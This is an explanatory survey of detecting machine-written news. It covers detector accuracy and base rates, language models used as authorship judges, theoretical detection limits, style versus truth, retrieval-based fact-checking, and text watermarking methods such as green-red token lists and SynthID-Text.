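Suppose an editor had run this classifier on 1,000 articles, of which 100 were machine-written. It would have flagged 26 of those 100 correctly. It would also have flagged 9% of the 900 human articles, which is 81. Of the 107 flags, only 26 would have been right, or about one in four, and 74 machine-written articles would have passed unnoticed. In general, if $t$ is the true positive rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the base rate, the share of flags that are right is

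$$\frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this formula to OpenAI's classifier and to two hypothetical detectors that catch 97% of machine-written text.

| Detector | Half the texts are machine-written | 10% are | 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 26%, wrongly flags 9% (OpenAI, 2023) | 74% | 24% | 3% |
| Catches 97%, wrongly flags 1% | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| Catches 97%, wrongly flags 0.01% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% |

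When machine-written text is rare, reducing false positives helps more than catching more of it. If OpenAI's classifier had caught all 100 machine-written articles, 45% of its flags would still have been wrong. If it had kept its low detection rate but wrongly flagged only 1% of human articles, about three quarters of its flags would have been right. Even a correct flag shows only that a machine wrote the article, which may still be accurate.

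### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the best commercial detectors had false positive rates low enough to make a flag meaningful. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them, along with an open-source classifier trained on GPT-2's output. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 300 news articles, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages by 99 authors and 297 passages that newer models wrote from simple requests.

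| Detector | News: human articles flagged (Jabarian and Imas) | News: machine-written articles missed, by model (Jabarian and Imas) | Human passages flagged (Epoch AI) | Machine-written passages missed (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 0–0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 0–1.0% | 4% | 0.3% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0–1.7% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Open-source classifier | 78% | 6–14% | not tested | not tested |

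Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector in each genre, using the same texts they tested it on. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, so a platform that applied one setting to everything might not do as well. Epoch AI avoided this problem by using each detector's default setting. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) did the same in a comparison of seven detectors, and also ranked Pangram first, with GPTZero second. In that comparison, Originality.ai caught more machine-written text but also wrongly flagged more human text. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of the 19 human passages that Originality.ai flagged were fiction.

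A detector that produced no false positives in 495 passages could still produce some later. If its true false-positive rate were 0.6%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing that test without a mistake. On a platform that checks a million human posts a day, a 0.6% rate would mean 6,000 posts wrongly flagged each day.

Public benchmarks such as RAID let developers compare detectors on the same texts. But *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) warns that a detector tuned to common benchmarks may fail when a conference or university uses it, and recommends building and testing detectors for specific purposes.

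Some people can also recognise machine-written text well. Jabarian and Imas cite a 2025 paper by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer in which people who often use chatbots for writing did so successfully. This fits the earlier evidence that practice helps. But there are too few such readers to screen more than a small part of what appears online.

### Asking a language model

In May 2026, someone accused a writer of using AI for a story shortlisted for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude, and many people mocked it for this. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue that Granta's only mistake was trying this method a few months too early.

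In one test, language models received a single text and an instruction to judge who wrote it, with no web access or examples. On 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same as the detector Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

Language models have only recently become able to tell machine-written text from human text. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o was right 55% of the time in 2024, when guessing would have been right half the time. GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 at Pangram's standard price. A language model can also quote the phrases it relied on, which gives an editor something to check.

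The choice of model matters a good deal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, wrongly flagged about 14% of the sample's fully human documents. If a tenth of the articles an editor checked were machine-written, about three in five of the model's flags would be wrong.

One member of the team works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, so the detectors that did best belong to companies with a stake in the result. Epoch AI separately found no false positives for Pangram, which makes this less worrying. The models may also have been trained on the public datasets, so Desai and colleagues tested 200 stories from after the training cutoffs and found that accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

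Another test used 1,000 news articles published after all the models had come out. The leading models matched Pangram's labels on 93% to 98% of these, and flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram labeled human. The correct labels are unknown because nobody had verified how the journalists worked. This test is the closest to real use but has the least certain answers. The human texts in the other tests mostly date from before ChatGPT, so their origin is certain, but they don't show how detectors treat people who write today, some of whom may have picked up habits from chatbots.

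Several models could also identify the company whose model wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for no more than 35% of those from eight other companies. They attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues suspect that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's output. An investigator who relied on these attributions could blame the wrong company for a false article.

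### What lowers accuracy

Rewriting machine-written text, by hand or with software, generally makes it harder to detect, though newer detectors handle this better than older ones. Having a model imitate a particular author also makes its text harder to detect. When Epoch AI tested this, the detector Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each missed about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing.

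Many social media posts are under 50 words, and short texts contain less evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote them. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still worked fairly well on passages this short, but that GPTZero and Originality.ai were not suitable.

Most of the published figures are for English. Desai and colleagues excluded all other languages from their false positive rate because they suspected that some of the supposedly human texts were machine translations. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested ten language models and four commercial detectors on Arabic articles. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest accuracy and a low false positive rate, but some other tools labelled most human articles as machine-written. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which detectors were biased against people writing in a second language.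 One likely reason is that these writers use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary.

When a person and a machine both contribute to a text, there may be no correct answer about who wrote it. Someone may have a chatbot polish a rumour they wrote, or put a chatbot's ideas in their own words. Desai and colleagues treated these as separate cases. The leading closed models nearly always identified human prose, even when the ideas came from a machine. When a model had written up or edited a person's ideas, these detectors identified the machine's part in only 77% to 81% of the sample documents.

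That result depends on what counts as machine-written. The datasets count any text that has passed through a language model as machine-written, and the lightest edits in one of them changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text "AI-assisted" only when the editing exceeds a certain amount, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these documents. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* found that even Pangram has a high false positive rate under some definitions, particularly those that do not depend on who first produced the text. A newsroom that wants to know whether its reporters use chatbots at all needs a different threshold from one that wants to catch articles written entirely by a machine.

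### Is there a limit?

In March 2023, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection would become harder as language models improved, whatever the method. Their argument uses the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Let $M(s)$ be the probability that a machine produces the text $s$, and $H(s)$ the probability that a person does. Then

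$$\text{TV}(M,H) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\,\lvert M(s)-H(s)\rvert$$

The total variation distance between machine-written and human text is 0 if machines and people produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. It is the largest gap between true and false positive rates that any detector can achieve. For example, if the distance is 0.2 and a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 21% of machine-written ones.

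The bound on the AUROC follows from this. On the curve, the true positive rate can never exceed the false positive rate plus TV, and it can never exceed 1. The area under the highest curve that these limits allow is

$$\text{AUROC} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance between the distributions of machine-written and human text is 0.2, even the best possible detector has an AUROC of no more than 0.68. Catching 90% of machine-written texts with a false positive rate of 1% requires a distance of at least 0.89.

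The theorem holds for any two distributions and assumes almost nothing about language models. The pessimistic conclusion also requires the distance between the distributions to shrink as models get better at imitating people. Sadasivan and colleagues call this assumption intuitive but admit that it is very difficult to check, because there are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each.

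Two experiments suggest that larger language models produce text closer to the text they imitate. In one, small neural networks learned to imitate artificial sequences three tokens long, and the larger networks came closer. In the other, researchers sorted all tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared GPT-2's output with web text. The distance between the two fell as GPT-2 got larger. But this crude grouping hides most of the differences between two texts, so the true distances could be much greater. Neither experiment tested a post-trained model, and post-training may take a model's writing further from ordinary web text.

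Mitchell and colleagues doubted the assumption that larger models write text closer to human text, because DetectGPT still worked well on the largest public models at the time. Their figures support this doubt less clearly. On news reports, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.99 for GPT-2 and 0.95 for the much larger GPT-NeoX, and on Wikipedia paragraphs it fell from 0.99 to 0.79. But one detector's decline does not show that the text became closer to human text, because a better detector might have found differences that DetectGPT missed.

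Recent results give stronger evidence than either side had in 2023. The statistical distance between machine and human text is at least as large as any detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. A detector that catches 97% of machine-written texts and flags 0.01% of human ones therefore shows that the distance is about 0.97 or more for the kinds of text tested. The leading models of 2026 write far better than GPT-2, but the distance between their ordinary output and human text is still far too large for the bound to prevent detection. A watermark, which deliberately changes a model's choice of words, would increase the distance further. The bound may still matter for very short posts and for models trained to imitate a particular group of people.

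Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but point out that it applies to a single sample. Anyone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can usually read hundreds of its posts. If all of them come from the same source, small differences add up. For example, one toss can hardly distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time (a distance of 0.1), but 400 tosses can distinguish them about 98% of the time.

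Chakraborty and colleagues show that the distance between two collections of $n$ samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows, as long as the two sources differ at all. If $\delta$ is the distance for one sample and $\varepsilon$ the desired AUROC, the number of samples required is of the order of

$$n \sim \frac{1}{\delta^2}\,\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If machine text becomes twice as close to human text, a detector needs about four times as many samples. Each sentence can count as a sample, so long articles are easier to detect than short ones. In one experiment with a simple classifier, judging two passages from the same source together, rather than one alone, raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, supports this reply and calls the conclusion drawn from single samples pessimistic.

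The basic formula in this reply requires independent samples, and an account that posts the same message in slightly different words supplies much less evidence than the number of posts suggests. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to dependent samples, but more of them are needed. They also assume the best possible detector, which would require the exact probability of every text for both the machine and the person. Real detectors only approximate this. If one misclassifies a certain person's style as a machine's, it will probably make the same error on all their posts, and more samples would then make the wrong verdict more confident.

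All the samples must also come from the same source. An account whose owner writes some posts and generates others fits neither hypothesis. The reply also doesn't help with a single anonymous article, or with a hundred accounts that post once each, unless an investigator has some other reason to think one operator runs them all.

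## Telling false news from true news

The best authorship detectors now identify most machine-written articles, but an editor usually cares more about whether an article is true. Even with a detector that never made a mistake about authorship, an editor who rejected only machine-written articles would lose any true ones among them and let through any false articles written by people.

| Who wrote the article | Content | Editor's decision | Correct? |
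|---|---|---|---|
| A person | True | Publish | Yes |
| A person | False | Publish | No |
| A machine | True | Reject | No |
| A machine | False | Reject | Yes |

An editor who tries to filter out false news by rejecting machine-written articles will, even with a perfect detector, publish every false article written by a person and reject every accurate one written by a machine. This shortcut could still be useful if machines wrote nearly all the false news and hardly any of the true news.

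### Machine-written articles in American newspapers

Accurate machine-written news is common. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in summer 2025. (Some of the researchers work for Pangram.) Pangram labelled about 5% of the articles machine-written and another 4% a mixture of human and machine writing. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather had the highest scores of any topic. Pangram flagged 81% of the weather reports from one large owner, Advance Publications, which discloses that it uses AI for them. The editor in the table would reject all of these, even the accurate ones.

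In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

Russell and colleagues also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one false claim in 41% of the machine-written articles and 5% of the human-written ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. Machine authorship is therefore a warning sign of inaccuracy in American newspapers.

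Pangram would still make a poor filter. Out of 1,000 articles like those in the study, it would label about 52 machine-written, and some 21 of these would contain a false claim. It would label about 909 human, and about 45 of these (5%) would contain one. Leaving aside the mixed articles, an editor who rejected the machine-written ones would lose 31 sound articles and still publish about two-thirds of those with errors. This estimate is rough because the 5% comes from only five articles. The true figure could plausibly be 2% or 11%, in which case the editor would publish about half or more than four-fifths of the articles with errors. Most of these errors are also probably accidents rather than hoaxes, and the count gives a misdated event the same weight as an invented quotation.

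### Harder cases

If a person writes a false rumour in English and a language model translates it into Spanish, whether an authorship detector flags the translation depends on what the detector's makers count as machine writing. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. The detector Pangram gave the translations machine-likelihood scores that were on average 13% lower than those of the originals. Translation hid machine authorship much more often than it made human work look machine-written, so Pangram would probably classify the translated rumour as human-written. A stricter detector might flag it, but would also flag an accurate translation. Filtering by authorship would also affect readers unevenly, since Pangram flagged 31% of the newspaper articles in other languages, most of them Spanish, compared with 8% of those in English.

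Someone might alter a journalist's report on a council's budget, changing a cut of 4% to 40%. A person wrote the article, and a person may well have made the change. Nothing in the prose reveals the error, so the only way to detect it is to look up the budget.

Satire is difficult for the opposite reason. It is full of false statements, but the writer does not present them as fact, so it is not misinformation. Software that checks each sentence literally would flag it anyway. The same text becomes misinformation if another website copies it without saying that it is a joke.

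A fair opinion piece under an invented byline may contain nothing false except the author's name. The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed invented seven journalists, and Russell and colleagues found a newspaper, the *Argonaut*, whose reporters appeared to be AI personas. To expose a false byline, an investigator has to check whether the named person exists, which is closer to campaign detection than to reading the article. Even a genuine byline does not prove that the named person wrote the text. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in three leading national papers for AI use, compared with 0.7% of their news articles, and many of the flagged pieces carried the names of prominent guests such as senators and chief executives.

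### Why style is a poor guide to truth

Researchers had some reason to hope that style would reveal falsehood. People tend to write differently when they lie, and classifiers that look at wording and sentence structure have had some success with human deception. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, argue that this success will not carry over to language models. (Stylometry is the measurement of style.) The argument has three premises:

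1. Style can expose a human lie because liars write differently from honest people.
2. A language model writes in the same style whether its statements are true or false.
3. Honest writers use the same models as dishonest ones, for instance to complete or edit their sentences.

If all three hold, a classifier can learn to recognise a model's style, but recognising it reveals only that a model wrote the text.

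To test the second premise, Schuster and colleagues had the news generator Grover answer questions about CNN articles, and labelled each answer true or false by hand. They then trained Grover's detector on some of the answers and tested it on others. It told true from false with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always giving the more common label. Part of that accuracy came from length, because longer answers have more room for an error. A classifier that used only length scored 56%. The same kind of detector was better at identifying authorship. It separated Grover's answers from human ones with 83% accuracy, and could tell with 95% accuracy whether a news article ended in a single sentence by GPT-2.

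In another experiment, they reversed the meaning of a few statements in New York Times articles. The detector was 53% accurate when they altered two statements and 65% accurate when they altered ten. This resembles the case of the budget figure, but it hardly tests the premise about language models, because journalists had written nearly every word. It does support the simpler point that a small edit contains too little text to have a recognisable style. The labels were also unreliable, since the added word had changed the meaning in only 60% of the altered articles that human readers had accepted as real.

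The second premise is the weakest. In the experiment with questions it was true almost by construction, because the same model answered every question in the same way and some of the answers were wrong. But a request for propaganda is quite different from a request for a summary, and that difference may well affect the style. An accuracy of 71% is also noticeably better than chance. The experiments therefore show that style is unreliable evidence of falsehood, but not that it is no evidence at all.

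Schuster and colleagues also compared two volunteers on about 100 of the answers. The one who had only the text, like the detector, achieved an F1 score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect, and the one who could consult outside sources achieved 0.84. With only one person in each condition, the gap may partly reflect who was more careful, but it is about what one would expect if the text alone is not enough to tell whether an answer is true.

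### Detectors that mistake machine style for falsehood

A classifier trained to detect false news by its style may learn to detect machine-written text instead. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten classifiers on celebrity news that included true and false stories by people and false stories by ChatGPT. The classifiers caught at least 98% of ChatGPT's false stories, compared with 56% to 78% of those written by people.

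The classifiers that caught machine-written falsehoods also rejected many true stories that ChatGPT had paraphrased, accepting only 24% to 58% of them as true. Every machine-written story in the training material had been false, so a classifier could score well by treating machine style as a sign of falsehood. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased true stories to the training material, the classifiers accepted 89% to 95% of such stories. The share of human-written falsehoods they caught also rose by 6 to 13 percentage points, presumably because the shortcut no longer worked.

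Chen and Shu reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that machine-written misinformation can be harder to detect than human-written misinformation. To try to hold the meaning constant, they had ChatGPT paraphrase false political news articles written by people, rewrite them to be more convincing, or write new articles from their opening sentences. Ten people recruited online then judged whether articles were factual, without looking anything up, and so did GPT-4. The table gives the share of false articles that they recognised as false.

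| Version of the false article | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Paraphrased | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| Rewritten to be more convincing | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| Expanded from the opening | 21.4% | 22.0% |

Human judges did clearly worse than on the originals only when the articles had been rewritten or expanded. Paraphrasing, which changes the author but little else, made almost no difference, so the larger drops probably have less to do with machine authorship than with the instruction to be convincing. Expanding an article from a few opening sentences may also remove details that made the original look suspicious. ChatGPT's versions were not always harder to detect. On celebrity news, GPT-4 caught about 5% of ChatGPT's false stories and 3.8% of the human originals.

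Chen and Shu's generated collection also contains no true articles, so a judge who called everything false would have scored 100%. The low scores show that people found the rewritten articles more credible, but they might also have found true articles more credible if written in that style.

A difference in training helps explain the two studies' seemingly conflicting results. The classifiers in the celebrity experiment had been trained on thousands of ChatGPT's falsehoods and could learn the patterns in its writing. Chen and Shu's judges had no such training, so they had to go by how credible an article sounded. Style influenced the verdict in both studies, but whether it helped or hurt detection depended on what the judge had learned to associate with it.

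In *Synthetic Lies*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied what makes generated misinformation sound credible. They had GPT-3 write 500 pieces of misinformation about Covid-19 from outlines of real examples. The model added details such as names and affiliations in 68% of them, drew conclusions in 30%, adopted a personal tone in 28% and admitted uncertainty or limitations in 13%. It used more emotional language than the human writers and far less slang.

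Media literacy courses teach readers to look for some of these habits. Zhou and colleagues applied a checklist drawn from journalists' advice to 120 pairs of human and machine texts. Reasons to trust the sources appeared in 28% of GPT-3's texts and 14% of the human ones, and mentions of uncertainty or other possibilities appeared in 19% and 1%. A named professor at a named university reassures readers, but GPT-3 can name a professor who doesn't exist, so the checklist is useful only to readers who look the professor up.

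The effect on software was smaller. A detector that had won a 2021 competition on Covid-19 misinformation missed 27 of GPT-3's 500 texts and two of 500 human ones. Some of the 27 misses may not have been mistakes, because 13 of those texts contained some accurate information, and GPT-3 occasionally produced text that cast doubt on the claim it was supposed to promote.

### A competition between people and a model

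These experiments mostly used text that researchers had generated in bulk. In a spring 2024 competition at Pennsylvania State University, 110 students and staff used chatbots to write 252 fake news stories. Another 84 people then judged 18 stories each, half fake and half real, without using the internet. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the judges' answers with GPT-4o's.

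The people and the model each recognised about 60% of the fakes. GPT-4o recognised 68% more of the real stories than the people did. Even if it recognised all of them, the people recognised fewer than 60%, so they were only a little better than chance overall. The judges knew that some stories were fake, and Wang and colleagues think this made them too suspicious of the real ones. In an ordinary news feed, where most stories are real, that much suspicion would do more harm than good.

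GPT-4o's success with real stories may not carry over to fresh news. The test used only 35 real stories, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the model did well because it had trained on recent material from the internet. If so, it was recognising articles or events from its training data, which would help little with a story that broke this morning. It also had trouble with fake stories about local matters, where its knowledge was presumably limited.

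### Checking claims against evidence

Human fact-checkers compare what an article says with other sources, and software can do the same in three steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** A model picks out the statements that someone could check and makes each one intelligible on its own. "It fell by 40% last year" might become "Northfield Council cut its library budget by 40% in 2025".
2. **Retrieve evidence.** A search finds documents that bear on the claim, such as the council's published accounts.
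3. **Compare.** A model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is not enough to decide.

The verdict does not depend on who wrote the article or how well it is written. If the accounts are online and give the cut as 4%, comparing the article with them reveals the altered figure. The rumour and its Spanish translation should receive the same verdict. This method uses retrieval to check existing text, though a developer can use similar retrieval to make a chatbot refuse a request.

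A fact-checking system can fail at any step, and an overall score doesn't show which one. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore scores 16 models separately on claim extraction, retrieval and justification. Four of the 16 also judge the answers, which weakens the design because models tend to rate their own text more highly.

Finding the right evidence seems to be a large part of the problem. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they lacked information. Without outside sources, standard models had macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to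 0.3, and models trained to reason at length did little better. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's own articles were available online. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database, the best score rose to 0.90.

The score of 0.90 was easier to reach because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mainly had to pick the summary that matched the claim and copy its rating. This is useful, since politicians repeat themselves and old hoaxes come back, but it does not show that a model can check a claim nobody has checked before. The low scores somewhat understate the models' ability, because careful people can disagree over whether a claim is "Half True" or "Mostly True". DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 was right almost 70% of the time when it had to choose only between true and false.

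The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer chatbots with web access did fairly well in NPR's 2026 test on foreign propaganda.

### Fact-checking when the evidence is supplied

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well models read evidence when they don't have to search for it. Open-weight models received 300 real claims, each with the evidence that human annotators had collected for it, mixed with irrelevant passages. The best single model, with 9 billion parameters, gave the right verdict on 186 claims, or 62%. A model from the same family with 27 billion parameters got only 156 right, because it declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

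Asking the smaller model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking a majority vote raised its total to 196. The researchers also tried a more elaborate procedure that they call a Tribunal:

- Two models separately propose quotations from the evidence for or against the claim.
- Ordinary software confirms that each quotation really appears in the source.
- Another model assesses what each quotation establishes, without being told which side it is meant to support.
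- Software works out the verdict from the quotations that survive, or abstains if none do.

The Tribunal abstained on almost half the claims. Its verdicts were right 77% to 81% of the time, depending on the models involved. Replacing its abstentions with the single model's verdicts gave 195 right answers in total, almost the same as the vote and at a similar cost. The Tribunal's advantage is that it leaves quotations for a person to inspect. However, the software can confirm only that a quotation is genuine, not that the model has interpreted it correctly.

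These models are small enough to run on a single machine, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. The researchers also deliberately included many claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, which are the hardest to judge. But real conditions are harder in another way, because nobody supplies the evidence. In the team's earlier experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model working from archived web pages was right less often than it would have been by giving the same verdict every time.

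### When the evidence runs out

For a new event, there may be no evidence to retrieve. An hour after an explosion, the only pages about it may be the rumours themselves, and the right answer is that there is not enough evidence. Models are bad at giving this answer. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in a recent competition on this kind of fact-checking, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. In their own experiment, when they withheld the relevant evidence and left only irrelevant passages, the models still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, since a model can draw on its training data, but the passages did not justify them.

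Many local claims never get other coverage that could confirm or refute them. If a town's only newspaper has closed, a false story about its school board may never be contradicted. Software that rejects stories because no other source confirms them would reject true local scoops as well as false ones, while software that accepts stories because no source contradicts them would accept both.

Retrieved evidence can be false. Wei and colleagues warn that people can plant misleading documents in the collections that fact-checking systems search, or make such documents more likely to appear in the results. This is the data void problem again, except that the fact-checker is the one deceived. Counting how many sources agree offers little protection if they copied one another.

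Even with reliable and complete evidence, a system can miss articles that mislead without saying anything false. An article that reports a rise in burglaries in March but omits a larger fall in February will pass a sentence-by-sentence fact-check. To catch it, a system would have to work out what readers are likely to conclude, in this case that burglary is becoming more common, and check that conclusion. People can reasonably disagree about what an article implies, so two competent fact-checkers may reach different verdicts even when both have the facts right.

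A mistaken automated fact-check can also leave readers worse off than no check. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read a convincing but wrong explanation judged claims less accurately than people who had no explanation. Showing readers the retrieved passages was safer. In another experiment they cite, fact-checks by a language model did not help readers tell true headlines from false ones.

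## Watermarks and records of origin

Detectors and fact-checkers start from a finished text, but a company that runs a language model can act earlier, by adding a watermark as the model writes. A watermark is a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but software can recognise. Because the software looks for a known pattern, it doesn't need to rely on natural differences between machine and human writing. Text watermarks were a research proposal in early 2023, and by August 2026 European law required AI companies to mark the text their models generate.

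### Green and red tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that changes only how software picks each token, so the model needs no retraining. Each new token takes four steps:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as usual. A higher score means a higher probability.
2. Software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number. The number looks random, but the same token and key always produce the same one.
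3. The number determines how the software splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list always contains the same share of the tokens, for example half.
4. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, then picks the next token at random in the usual way.

The bonus that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in their main example multiplies the odds of picking a green token over a red one by about seven. If two words fit equally well and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time.

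The detector does not need the model. Anyone with the key can rebuild the two lists at each position and count how many tokens are green. A person who has never seen the lists will pick green tokens about as often as chance predicts, and the detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $G$ is the number of green tokens, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

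If the green list contains half the vocabulary, a text of 200 tokens (about 150 words) would have 100 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A text with 140 green tokens has 40 more than expected, so $z$ is about 5.7. If someone rewrites the text and leaves only 115 green tokens, $z$ falls to about 2.1. With the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest, the detector would flag the original but miss the rewritten version. The table adds two more invented cases.

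| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | $z$ | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked article | 200 | 140 | 5.7 | Yes |
| The same article, rewritten | 200 | 115 | 2.1 | No |
| A longer article, rewritten to the same degree | 800 | 460 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Watermarked social media post | 50 | 35 | 2.8 | No |

Length makes a large difference. The short post has the same share of green tokens as the first article (70%), but it has too few tokens to rule out chance.

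At a threshold of 4, the formula predicts that the detector will wrongly flag about three human texts in 100,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the real rate is somewhat higher. One cause is repetition. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that names him 20 times gets 20 green tokens from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair of words only once.

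They also tested the method on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, which a small language model had written from the openings of news-like web pages. The detector caught 98.4% of the passages, which averaged 159.5 green tokens each.

### Google's SynthID-Text

Google uses a different method in its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament. In a small version with three rounds, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, and a likely token may be drawn several times. The software then uses a secret key and the last four tokens to give each candidate three scores, each 0 or 1, and pairs the candidates at random. The first round compares first scores, the second compares second scores, and the third compares third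 scores. The higher score wins each match, with ties settled at random. The final winner becomes the next token in the text.

To check a text, a detector averages all the scores of all its tokens:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t)$$

where $m$ is the number of rounds and $g_\ell(x_t)$ is the score of token $x_t$ in round $\ell$. Ordinary text should average about 0.5, because each score is effectively a coin toss. Watermarked text averages more, because its tokens won their tournaments.

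This method is better for the quality of the writing. Kirchenbauer's bonus makes unlikely words more common. The tournament draws its candidates from the model's own probabilities, and averaged over all possible random scores, each token comes up exactly as often as it would without a watermark. However, the tournament makes a model's answers to the same question somewhat less varied.

Google tested whether users noticed watermarking by sending a random share of real Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Dathathri and colleagues compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, people compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and did not significantly prefer either version.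 These trials are good evidence that watermarking does not noticeably harm a chatbot's answers. They did not test how well the watermark survives once people copy, shorten and edit the text.

Dathathri and colleagues also found that SynthID-Text worked consistently across languages. Statistical detectors often don't, so a watermark could be especially useful to editors who work in languages other than English.

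Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, and traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. By December 2026, the watermark covered the company's older models as well as its new ones, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Fact-checkers, news organisations and researchers could apply to use the detector, but it was not open to the public.

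### Text that leaves little choice

Both methods influence which word the model chooses, so they need text in which it has a choice. After "Barack", the next word is almost always "Obama". If the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99% and the word is on the red list, the bonus for green words only reduces that probability to about 93%, even if every alternative is green. The model will still nearly always write "Obama", which doesn't help the detector. SynthID-Text has the same limitation, since a tournament among eight copies of "Obama" can only produce "Obama".

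Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version of their method that never picks a red token. A detector can recognise its output from as few as 16 tokens, but the model can't write "Barack Obama" when "Obama" is red. The version with a bonus avoids this problem but needs longer texts. Most of the passages the detector missed in that version had little variety, and in these the model had typically recited human writing from its training data. The detector caught every passage in the three-quarters with the most variety.

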